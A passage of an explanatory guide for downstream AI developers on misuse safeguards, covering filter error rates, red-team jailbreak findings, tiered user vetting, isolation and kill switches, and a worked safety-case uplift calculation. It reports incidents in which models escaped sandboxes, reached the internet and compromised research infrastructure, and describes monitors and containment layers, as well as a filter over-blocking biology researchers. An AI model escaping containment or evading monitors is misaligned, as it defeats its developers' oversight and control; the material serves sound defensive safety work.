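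The same arithmetic shows why a company should not ban people for a single flag. A user who sends ten harmless requests a day has about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in a month. The chance of three or more would be only about 0.4% if false alarms were random, but a toxicologist doing ordinary work will set off the same filter repeatedly. Repeated flags are a good reason for someone to review an account before deciding whether to ban it.

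### How much a second filter adds

Developers often combine safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The benefit depends on whether the safeguards make the same mistakes. Suppose that two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests:

If their errors are independent: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% get past both

If the second misses half of what the first misses: 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% get past both

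With 10 harmful requests a day, about 9 a year get through in the first case and about 91 in the second. A developer that multiplies the two miss rates without checking for shared errors could understate the risk tenfold.

On a sample of prompts from Sharma and colleagues' human test, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against refusal training alone, 2% with an input filter added and 0.5% with both input and output filters. The output filter therefore let through about a quarter of the attacks that had got past the other two defences. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made less similar errors than two separate classifiers did, even though all of them learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute.

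Combining different kinds of safeguard is therefore better than running two similar guard models. To measure how much two filters' misses overlap, the developer has to test the second filter on the harmful requests that the first one missed. This requires a large test set. If the first filter misses 5% of harmful requests, a set of 2,000 leaves only 100 for testing the second.

### How safeguard strength varies

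The UK's AI Security Institute tries to break companies' safeguards to help improve them. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The effort required had risen sharply in some cases. Experts needed 10 minutes to get answers to biological misuse requests from one leading model, and more than 7 hours for another released six months later.

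Progress was uneven. Some recent models could still be jailbroken with basic, widely available methods, while others took specialists many hours. Models were usually best defended against biological misuse. The speaker in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* described one model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The institute also found open-weight models particularly hard to protect.

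In data from a public attack competition, a model's general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance to attack. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing them. A downstream developer therefore cannot assume that a capable original model has strong safeguards, or that the upstream developer's filters cover the field in which the modified model has improved.

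The UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration problem. Fable 5 withstood more than 1,000 hours of attacks in an external bounty programme without a universal jailbreak, though the institute made progress towards one in a brief test before launch. In February 2026, the institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

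### Privacy, cost and blocked professionals

Monitoring means keeping records of what people ask, and many businesses object. Banks, law firms and drug companies handle information that outsiders may not see. To address this, Anthropic lets business customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send alerts to the customer, whose staff review them. OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

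This arrangement is good for catching stolen logins and rogue employees. It is weaker if the customer is misusing the model, because the alerts may then go to the people responsible. The customer must also pay for storage and have staff who can judge an alert. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the design feedback came from a self-selected group of large buyers. A downstream developer with small customers would probably have to review the alerts itself and tell users plainly what it keeps and for how long.

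Small firms can fairly object to the cost of filters. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard has more than twice as many parameters as Cisco's 8-billion-parameter security model, so the filter could need more memory than the model it protects. Screening in two stages lowers the cost. In Cunningham and colleagues' version without a probe, the first classifier cost a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the pair cost about 43% as much as running the second classifier on everything.

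Smaller businesses also need less human review. At the same error rate, a firm with 10,000 requests a day would get about ten false alarms a day, which one employee could check. The need for adversarial testing does not shrink in the same way, because a small firm's filter must also be tested by skilled attackers. Sharma and colleagues paid out $95,000 in their bounty programme. Firms that build on a hosted service can share some of this burden with the upstream developer if its filters cover their field.

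Filters may most often block the people with the best reasons to use a model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, a filter blocked almost all biology requests and rerouted them to a weaker model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting. Anthropic later rewrote the filter's rules with expert advice and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut the number of rerouted biology requests by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

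Better rules can stop a filter from blocking patients and students, but a filter cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker who asks the same question unless it has information about the user. Anthropic offers *Claude Mythos 5.2* to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. A specialist developer may have to vet its customers from the start, because a general filter could block all of them.

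## Restricting who can use the model, where it runs and what it can do

A developer on the mitigation route can also confine its model to a restricted environment by limiting who uses it, where it runs, what actions it can take, and the purpose or duration of use. These limits address different threats, so most deployments need several of them. For example, an authorised user on a closed network can still act on harmful advice from the model, and vetting users does not prevent someone from stealing the weights.

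A company can deploy the same model with different safeguards for different customers. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it describes as the same underlying model. Anyone can buy access to Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and only customers whom Anthropic has approved for security work or life-science research can use it. The case for releasing Mythos therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's checks on customers.

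### Limits on users

Restricting who can use a model keeps a dangerous capability away from anonymous users, whom the developer can hardly investigate or hold to account. The developer decides who has a legitimate need, checks each applicant's identity and work, signs a contract with those it accepts, and opens the model only to their accounts.

The most detailed public example is Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which covers Mythos and recent versions of two other Claude models. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers of access:

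| Tier | Work it permits | Approved users | Security controls the customer must confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a reported flaw is real | No default limit | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced at least every seven days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, development of attack tools | Up to 75 | Phishing-resistant login, seven-day keys, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks |
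| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | All of the Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |

An individual can apply only for Defense Access and must provide a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a security firm needs a recognised accreditation or similar proof. A smaller firm without accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can show recent work. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access. Approval for security work leaves the biology safeguards in place.

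A regulator should not treat the programme's two kinds of record as equal. Customers attest that they run background checks and control their devices, so the evidence for those controls is largely the customer's word. Anthropic's software enforces other conditions directly. Access works only in workspaces (separate areas of a customer's account) that an administrator has assigned to the programme, and each workspace stays inactive until it meets the requirements. If a customer exceeds its tier's user limit, all its workspaces lose access until the customer removes the extra users. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes a table that shows each workspace's status.

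A small developer can get similar evidence by comparing the login record with a dated list of approved users that notes what the developer checked for each. If a name appears in the login record but not on the list, the access limit has failed.

User caps also reduce the number of accounts that a thief can target. Suppose that each account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others:

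With 75 users: 1 − 0.99^75 ≈ 53% chance of at least one theft

With 25 users: 1 − 0.99^25 ≈ 22%

The login and key requirements help lower these figures, but vetting does not. A stolen key that expires within seven days is much less useful to a thief than a permanent one, and from 15 December 2026 Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys even in its lowest tier.

Vetting also cannot predict what an approved user will do later. A contract helps somewhat, because it can forbid sharing, allow audits and let the developer cut off access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Detecting such activity takes continued monitoring, so the programme requires data retention by default. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer surveillance of the specialists in exchange for models without the usual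 filters.

On 30 April 2026, OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders under a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). Anthropic had opened the first version of its programme about two weeks earlier.

For biology, OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity, an affiliation and the authority to apply for their organisation. Their research purpose must also fit the institution's mission. Checking this purpose provides context about the user that a filter lacks.

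OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before it gives them a less restricted service. The company concedes that its standard safeguards can greatly hinder researchers with beneficial aims.

### Limits on place

Limits on where a model runs determine which machines may hold it and who can reach those machines. They protect mainly against remote attackers, who might steal the weights or use the model without permission. They can also stop the model from reaching outside systems.

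The mildest restriction on where a model runs specifies a region or an operator. Anthropic charges 10% more to process Fable 5.2 requests only in the United States. On 30 November 2026 it made Mythos 5.2 available in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud for sensitive US government work. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) describes infrastructure that US citizens operate and that can handle data covered by US arms-export rules. Public-sector security teams still have to pass the verification programme, so this deployment restricts both where the model runs and who can use it.

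A developer that holds the weights can go further and run the model on its own premises with no internet connection. This makes remote theft much harder. A middle course is to allow a connection but cap how much data can leave. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes. The time needed to copy it out depends on the connection:

At 1 gigabit a second: 16 × 8 = 128 seconds

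With a cap of 50 megabytes a day: 16,000 / 50 = 320 days

Twelve people who each receive 100 answers of 5 kilobytes need 6 megabytes a day, so the cap would not affect them. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size could finish copying them in 80 days, which still leaves time for someone to notice. But a thief with a portable drive and access to the room could copy them in a few minutes. The limit therefore has to be combined with locked rooms, disabled ports and a list of every copy of the weights, including backups and the copy on the machine the developer used for fine-tuning.

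Protected hardware helps when the machine stands in a building that the developer does not control. Some processors can keep a program's memory encrypted while it runs, so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. The developer can tie the weights to such a processor:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate server.
2. When the machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret built into the chip.
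3. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved version.
4. If both are correct, the server sends the key, and the processor decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

The signed fingerprint, called an attestation, is unusually good evidence because it ties a particular machine to a particular version of the software, but it does not prove that the approved software is free of flaws. Researchers have repeatedly found physical attacks on protected processors, so the locked room is still necessary.

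Isolation also makes supervision harder, because the developer cannot see misuse if the logs never leave a closed network. Anthropic's cyber programme has a similar problem on Amazon's Bedrock service, which does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so Anthropic currently limits access there to organisations with an exemption from its data retention rule. A developer that installs a model on a customer's closed network therefore has to run any filters locally and name someone inside to read the alerts.

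A closed network also cannot stop an authorised user from reading a harmful answer on the screen, remembering it and acting on it somewhere else.

### Limits on actions

A model with tools can act directly by running code, changing files or sending messages, while a model that only writes text can do harm only if a person or another program acts on what it writes. Limits on actions protect against the model making mistakes or pursuing a goal in ways its operator did not intend, and against outsiders who plant instructions in the documents it reads.

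The usual approach is to forbid everything except what the task requires. The developer lists the tools the model may use and gives each one the narrowest permission that works, such as read-only access to a database. Any code the model writes runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that the developer can wipe after each task. If the task needs the network, the sandbox connects only to approved addresses. A person confirms any action that would be hard to reverse.

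The evidence consists of the configuration and logs of every tool call and every blocked attempt. If the log shows no blocked attempts, it may be that nothing forbidden was attempted or that the block is not working. The developer can check by regularly attempting a forbidden action and confirming that the system stops and records it.

These limits do not make the model's advice safer, and the tools on the list can still be misused. For example, a model can send confidential data to an approved site that accepts uploads. Developers should therefore approve few sites and limit access to read-only where possible.

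Models also differ in how likely they are to try to get around restrictions. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 showed a lower tendency to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. A downstream developer should not assume the same of a modified model, because fine-tuning might change this tendency too.

### OpenAI's containment incidents

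In 2026, OpenAI twice discovered that its models were less isolated than it had believed. In July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, its models got past controls that should have kept them off the internet. The models compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and some of Hugging Face's systems.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI tightened limits on where its models could run and what they could do. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) lists stronger sandboxing for any job that runs model-written code, more separation between risky jobs and the internet, and fewer standing privileges (permissions that stay in force even when nobody needs them). OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reviewed jobs individually before letting them resume.

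Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that these changes were not enough. On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks at two independent layers. On 23 October it announced that training had resumed with tighter security and no internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

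OpenAI published a fuller account of its controls on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises the arrangements for research models, which have three layers of isolation: a sandbox that restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models generate. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts the security team and automatically stops the job.

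OpenAI continually tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break through a boundary. This is much better than just reviewing the configuration, because the people who approved the configuration that failed in September presumably thought it was adequate. However, the test can reveal only weaknesses that current models can find. A more capable model may find others, so the testing needs to be repeated for each new model.

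OpenAI also has a central stop system, described in its *Control Room*, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself goes down. In September, the monitors noticed the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that the job stopped only after about two and a half hours. A fast switch would have saved little of that time if most of it went on deciding what to do, so the automatic stop is probably the more important change.

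A downstream developer can copy much of this on a small scale. It can choose in advance which alerts stop the model without anyone's approval. It can also rehearse a shutdown and time it. After every change to the model or the configuration, it can try to reach forbidden addresses from inside the sandbox.

The strictest isolation applies only to research, though. When OpenAI's staff start using a new model for everyday work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and then relies more on the model's behaviour, filters and monitoring. Downstream developers face the same trade-off, since every connection that makes a model more useful also makes it less isolated.

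### Limits on purpose and period

A purpose limit specifies what people may use the model for, and a time limit ends their permission on a set date. Both reduce exposure while the developer is still learning how the model behaves in use. They also prevent a common kind of drift, in which a company approves a tool for one job and people gradually start using it for riskier ones.

Product design can enforce limits on a model's use better than a contract alone, which depends on the user's honesty. By default, Anthropic's cyber programme covers only work on a customer's own systems, and a customer that wants to serve others needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic currently accepts two arrangements. In a managed service, the customer's staff operate the model and hand over finished work after reviewing it. In a constrained product, people use a defensive tool built on the model but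 cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept products in which outside users write the prompts.

Other downstream developers could use the same design. A security company might accept a client's code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Clients could not ask the model to write an attack, because the product would not accept typed requests. They could still submit code that they do not own, so the company would have to check ownership. As evidence, the company could provide the product's interface, a record of who approved each use and a sample of what clients received.

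The most convincing evidence of a time limit is an access key or licence that expires without anyone having to act. A pilot also needs a written plan that states its end date, what the developer will measure and which events will stop it early. The time limit does not prevent harm during the pilot, and it offers little protection if the developer renews access automatically.

The EU's AI Act offers a supervised pilot called an AI regulatory sandbox, which is a legal arrangement rather than an isolated computing environment. A provider develops or tests an AI system for a limited time under a plan agreed with a national authority, usually before putting the system on the market. The authority gives guidance on risks and legal duties, and can suspend the testing if it finds a serious risk that nobody can adequately reduce. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the provider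 can later use as evidence that the system complies with the act.

A provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the act, but it remains liable for damage to other people. The act does not require a closed network or vetted users, so a plan for a dangerous model would have to specify them.

The original act required every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox by August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline to August 2027 and added an EU-level sandbox, run by the AI Office, for some systems built on general-purpose models. Until then, a downstream developer's access to a sandbox depends on where it is based. The act has separate rules for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. These tests can last up to six months, and the provider can extend them by another six if it notifies the authority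 and explains why.

### A specification for a hospital laboratory

Suppose that a small company has fine-tuned an open 8-billion-parameter model to help a hospital laboratory interpret test results and plan approved research on dangerous viruses. The company's tests show that the model knows more about hazardous biology than the original did, and the company cannot show that the model is unable to help an attacker. It decides to run a six-month pilot with 12 members of staff. The specification might look like this:

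| Limit | Setting | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Twelve named staff with current biosafety training, who log in with a physical security key. The hospital removes leavers the same day. | Each week the laboratory manager compares the login record with the staff list. |
| Place | One server with a protected processor, in a locked room with no internet connection. A key server in another locked room holds the key to the weights. | Every night a program tries to connect to an outside address and raises an alarm if it succeeds. The key server stores an attestation from each start, and the hospital keeps a door record. |
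| Actions | The model can search a local reference library and write text. It cannot run code, order materials or control instruments. | A program compares the configuration with the approved version every day. Once a month, a tester asks the model to use a forbidden tool. |
| Purpose | Diagnosis and approved research projects only. Users enter a project number for each session. | The hospital's biosafety officer reads every session that the local filter flags and a random sample of the others. |
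| Period | Six months. The key to the weights expires on the last day. | Before the pilot, the company confirms on a test copy that the model stops when the key expires. |

The random sample is weaker than it looks. If each person holds ten sessions a day, the laboratory produces about 2,500 sessions in a month of 21 working days. Suppose that the officer reads 50 of them, and that one user misuses the model in five:

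1 − (1 − 50/2,500)^5 ≈ 10% chance of reading at least one

Over six months, the chance of catching the misuse rises to about 45%. Reading 250 sessions a month would give the officer a 41% chance in the first month, but it would take more than 12 hours at three minutes a session. Detection therefore has to rely mainly on the filter and the project numbers. A user who asks about a virus unrelated to their stated project stands out, a mismatch that no general filter would recognise.

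The company also holds copies of the weights at its own office, where the hospital's locks do not protect them. It should delete any copies it does not need, encrypt the rest and include them in the specification. Before sending an update, the company should repeat its hazard and refusal tests on the new version. Two people should then verify the file before anyone installs it.

If a check fails, the server should stop the model until someone has found the reason. Some of these stops will be unnecessary, so the laboratory needs a way to work without the model, and no patient's diagnosis should depend on it.

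The main remaining threat is a trusted member of staff who asks plausible questions within an approved project and misuses the answers elsewhere. A missing piece of advice might matter most to staff who have access to dangerous samples, though one could argue that the model adds little to what these experts can already do. The company would have to test how much the model helps trained laboratory workers as well as novices, and the hospital's controls on the samples would have to address the remaining risk.

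### Lost users, unequal access and pressure to widen

Restrictions exclude many people who would have used a model well. Some give up because approval takes too long. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. AppSec Santa's first-hand account, however, describes being blocked one morning and approved the same afternoon under the earlier version of the programme. Other customers cannot get access by any route, such as a company that wants to sell a security assistant its clients can question directly.

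The rules also favour established organisations. A new testing firm with excellent staff but no accreditation cannot get Red Team Access until it has been registered for a year. Each requirement is reasonable, since a criminal can easily set up a company, but together they give large firms an advantage over smaller competitors. A downstream developer with few customers could reduce this effect by accepting other evidence, such as a reference from a client it can call.

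Location also affects who can use a model. The European Commission confirmed only in September 2026 that the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos 5, although selected organisations had been using an earlier Mythos model since April (The News International, *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing*, 2026). Even approved users can lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In June 2026 Anthropic needed the US government's permission before it could restore Mythos to selected organisations (Moon, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, 2026). A hospital or utility that relies on a restricted model should plan for such an interruption.

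The better a restricted model works, the stronger the case for letting more people use it. Anthropic says that some of the organisations in its early programme reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026. One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen reviewed eight production systems in twelve days, which the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Defenders outside the programme could reasonably ask why they were denied access. Developers also have a commercial reason to widen access, since they lose revenue from every customer they exclude.

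Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic went from allowing only a handful of organisations to use a Mythos-level model to releasing a public version, Fable 5, in less than three months. Anthropic replaced the limit on users with filters on the public version. Whether this was a good exchange depends on how well the filters work, so a developer that widens access has to produce new evidence about whatever replaces the old limit.

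It helps if the company writes down the conditions for widening access before the pilot begins, while nobody is yet asking for an exception. If the hospital wants to extend its model from 12 laboratory staff to 400 clinicians, the company should treat this as a new deployment, because a manager who knows 12 users will notice an odd login but is unlikely to notice one among 400.

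## Building the argument that the measures are sufficient

A developer on the mitigation route has to explain why its safeguards and restrictions are together enough. Test results for individual measures cannot show this on their own. If a filter catches 95% of harmful requests, a regulator still needs to know how much harm the other 5% could lead to, and how much harm is acceptable. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective.

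The UK AI Security Institute has published a five-step procedure for evaluating safeguards. Some of its researchers also helped write a complete example of the argument that such an evaluation should support. Both documents are written for companies that build frontier models, so a downstream developer has to adapt them.

### The UK AI Security Institute's five steps

Suppose a company has fine-tuned an open model for biology research and wants to sell access to it through a website. In the company's tests, the model scores higher than the original on knowledge of dangerous pathogens. The company could work through the steps in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* as follows.

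The argument starts with what the safeguards must achieve. The institute suggests turning usage rules into requirements, so that a rule against using the model for malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent that use. The company should also specify in the requirement which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. The biology company might require its safeguards to prevent a person with no laboratory training and a small budget from getting substantial help with producing a pathogen. It can start from the upstream developer's usage policy, but should check that the policy covers the capability that fine-tuning added.

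The second step is a plan that lists the safeguards. The institute divides them into three kinds:

- System safeguards stop people who can use the model from getting harmful output. Refusals and filters belong here.
- Access safeguards keep attackers from using the model at all, for example through identity checks and account bans.
- Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. A company might pay outsiders to report jailbreaks and then update its filters.

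A small company can easily neglect maintenance because nothing visibly goes wrong at first. The plan should therefore name the person who repeats the tests after each retraining. If the upstream developer runs some of the filters, the plan should also say how the company will learn of changes to them. The institute's procedure does not cover theft of the model, so a company that holds the weights needs a separate argument about that risk, because a thief gets the model without the filters or the identity checks.

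Third, the company gathers evidence that the safeguards work. This can include attacks by a red team (people asked to defeat the safeguards), tests on fixed sets of harmful requests, and automated attacks. The institute considers it important that outsiders collect some of the evidence or assess what the company has collected. GovAI recommends reporting on each major deployment separately, since a company may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms. If the biology company also installs its model at a client's site, the results from its website will not cover that installation. GovAI also points out that current evaluations focus on model-level safeguards and leave gaps on access controls and monitoring, which a small developer may depend on most.

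The fourth step is to plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that worked at launch. The company should retest on fixed dates and also whenever it retrains the model, changes a filter or admits a new kind of customer.

Finally, the company decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are sufficient, and writes down why. The UK AI Security Institute sees value in letting outsiders criticise this justification and in publishing a version with sensitive details removed. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a short template, which would save a small developer from designing its own document. However, the procedure does not specify how strong the evidence must be, even though the company's decision depends on it.

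### The claims in an example safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could connect its test results to a limit on risk. It uses a hypothetical company whose AI assistant would meaningfully help attackers if it had no safeguards, so the company cannot argue that the model is incapable of the harm. The company's numbers are also hypothetical, and the paper reports no results from a deployed model.

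The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not increase expected harm of a certain kind above a threshold T. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, and the company could count it in deaths or financial damage per year. The supporting claims form a tree:

- The assistant can raise the risk above T only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
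- If the company keeps the safeguards in place and follows its own policies, the risk along that route stays below T.
  - The tests give a cautious estimate of the risk one month ahead.
  - That estimate is below T.
  - The company corrects any dangerous deployment within one month of detecting the problem.
- The safeguards stay in place, and stay effective, for as long as the assistant is deployed.

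Each claim needs its own evidence, so that a reviewer can reject one without disputing the rest. Most of the work goes into the cautious estimate. For this estimate, Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and they count only attempts on which a novice spends more than two weeks.

### Measuring how long the safeguards delay an attacker

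Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route to harm. They keep the set from the safeguard developers, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to those requests. The red team then tries to extract the requested information, in any order and with any wording. The company grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). For each tester, it plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent.

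Testing programmes already collect some of this information. Cunningham and colleagues asked testers to report how long each attack took to develop. But self-reported hours are a weak basis for a safety case, so a company that wants to draw these curves should keep its own record of the time.

The curves are useful only if the testers are at least as capable and determined as the attackers. In the example, the company hires contractors for their record of defeating safeguards, pays them a wage plus a bonus for success, and drops those who perform much worse than the rest. It also runs a public bounty programme that pays only for success. Contractors should not own shares in the company, because they would profit if the model passed. They may use anything a novice could, including other AI models, black markets and a cash budget.

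A real attacker may still work on the problem for much longer than any tester. Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) suggests compensating by giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or filters set to a looser threshold. It also advises keeping the red team separate from the people who develop the safeguards, because the two groups might otherwise overlook the same weaknesses.

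Account bans need a separate test, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, the company only tells a tester when it would have banned the account, and adds a time penalty. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers cannot use. If a tester spends 30 hours on attacks and incurs four bans, and each new account takes 15 hours, the total is:

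30 + 4 × 15 = 90 hours

Updates to the safeguards cause a similar difficulty. The imagined company updates its model and filters every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester with a universal jailbreak could fulfil every request in the set before the next update, while a real attacker could use only a few answers a day. In the test, the company therefore updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. A downstream developer that updates its filters once a month cannot claim the protection of daily updates in its own argument.

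The company then combines the testers' curves and extends the trend beyond the period tested. Clymer and colleagues consider this extrapolation difficult, which is one reason they want testing to continue after launch.

### Turning delay into expected harm

Delay matters because many attackers give up. To estimate how much it matters, the company builds an uplift model. Uplift is the extra expected harm that an AI model makes possible compared with a world without it:

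U = R_post − R_none

R_post is the annual risk with the protected assistant, and R_none is the annual risk if nobody deploys it. The company calculates each from the same ingredients:

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. p_none(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds without the assistant, and p_post(t) is the chance that it succeeds with the protected assistant. The integral averages the chance of success over attempts of every length.

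Clymer and colleagues' formula for R_none uses p_pre, the curve for an assistant without safeguards. This must be a mistake, because their definitions require p_none.

The red team's results enter through the last equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Q is the number of harmful requests an attacker would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests. Suppose an attacker makes two requests a day and needs 20 answers. With an unprotected assistant, this takes 10 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 40 as they would have had on day 10 with the unprotected assistant.

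The company must ask experts to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and the chance of success without AI (p_none). Tests of the unprotected model help estimate Q and p_pre. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. A developer could have two groups of volunteers do the same harmless substitute task, one with ordinary tools and the other with the model, which would provide evidence for p_none and p_pre.

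### A worked example

The numbers here are invented to show how the calculation works. There are 50 attempts a year, and each successful one does the same damage, so the company only needs to count successes. The threshold is an uplift of 0.1 additional successes a year, or one every ten years. The safeguards take up two months of each attacker's time.

| Length of attempt | Attempts a year | Success without AI | Success with the unprotected model | Success with safeguards |
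|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 30 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 3 months | 15 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 5 | 1% | 6% | 5.5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.065 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

People who try for one month give up before defeating the safeguards. Those who try for three months get one month of useful access, so their chance is 0.5%, the same as after one month with an unprotected model. Those who try for a year get ten useful months and, in this example, an assumed chance of 5.5%.

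The expected successes are the attempts in each row multiplied by their chance of success. With safeguards:

30 × 0 + 15 × 0.005 + 5 × 0.055 = 0.35

Subtracting the 0.065 successes that would happen without AI gives the uplift:

Unprotected model: 0.75 − 0.065 = 0.685

With safeguards: 0.35 − 0.065 = 0.285

The safeguards remove more than half of the uplift, but the remaining uplift is nearly three times the threshold, so the company is not allowed to deploy the model. If the formula for R_none had used p_pre, the uplift would have been 0.35 − 0.75 = −0.40, which would wrongly imply that releasing the model prevented attacks.

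Now suppose that the company also vets its customers, and that this denies access to 90% of the people who would misuse the model. They can still use ordinary tools, but the model adds nothing to their chances:

0.1 × 0.285 ≈ 0.029

This is well below 0.1, so the deployment passes. It would pass even if every filter and refusal failed, since the uplift would then be 0.1 × 0.685 ≈ 0.069. The vetting matters more than the filters in this deployment, so the company should use its best evidence to show that the vetting works.

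The pass assumes that vetting stops patient and impatient attackers equally often. If vetting instead stops all 45 shorter attempts, which also make up 90% of the total, and misses the five people who are prepared to spend a year, the uplift is 5 × (0.055 − 0.01) = 0.225, and the deployment fails. A patient attacker is also more likely to forge credentials properly or find a job at an approved laboratory. A company that reports the share of false applicants it caught should therefore say how hard those applicants had tried.

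Filters would have to be much stronger to replace the vetting. If the chance of success with the unprotected model rises steadily from 2% at three months to 5.5% at ten, the safeguards would have to take up about seven months of an attacker's time to bring the uplift down to 0.1. The argument also depends on the estimate of 50 attempts, because even with vetting that stops attackers at random, the deployment fails if there are more than about 175 attempts a year.

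A two-month delay is a demanding assumption because it amounts to about 350 hours of full-time work, and the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed only about seven hours to jailbreak the better defended of two models. Novices would be slower, and bans and repairs would add time, but a company cannot assume a two-month delay without testing its own safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports thousands of hours of testing before the model's launch, but that total covers several organisations, so it does not show how long one persistent attacker would need.

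### How fast a developer has to respond

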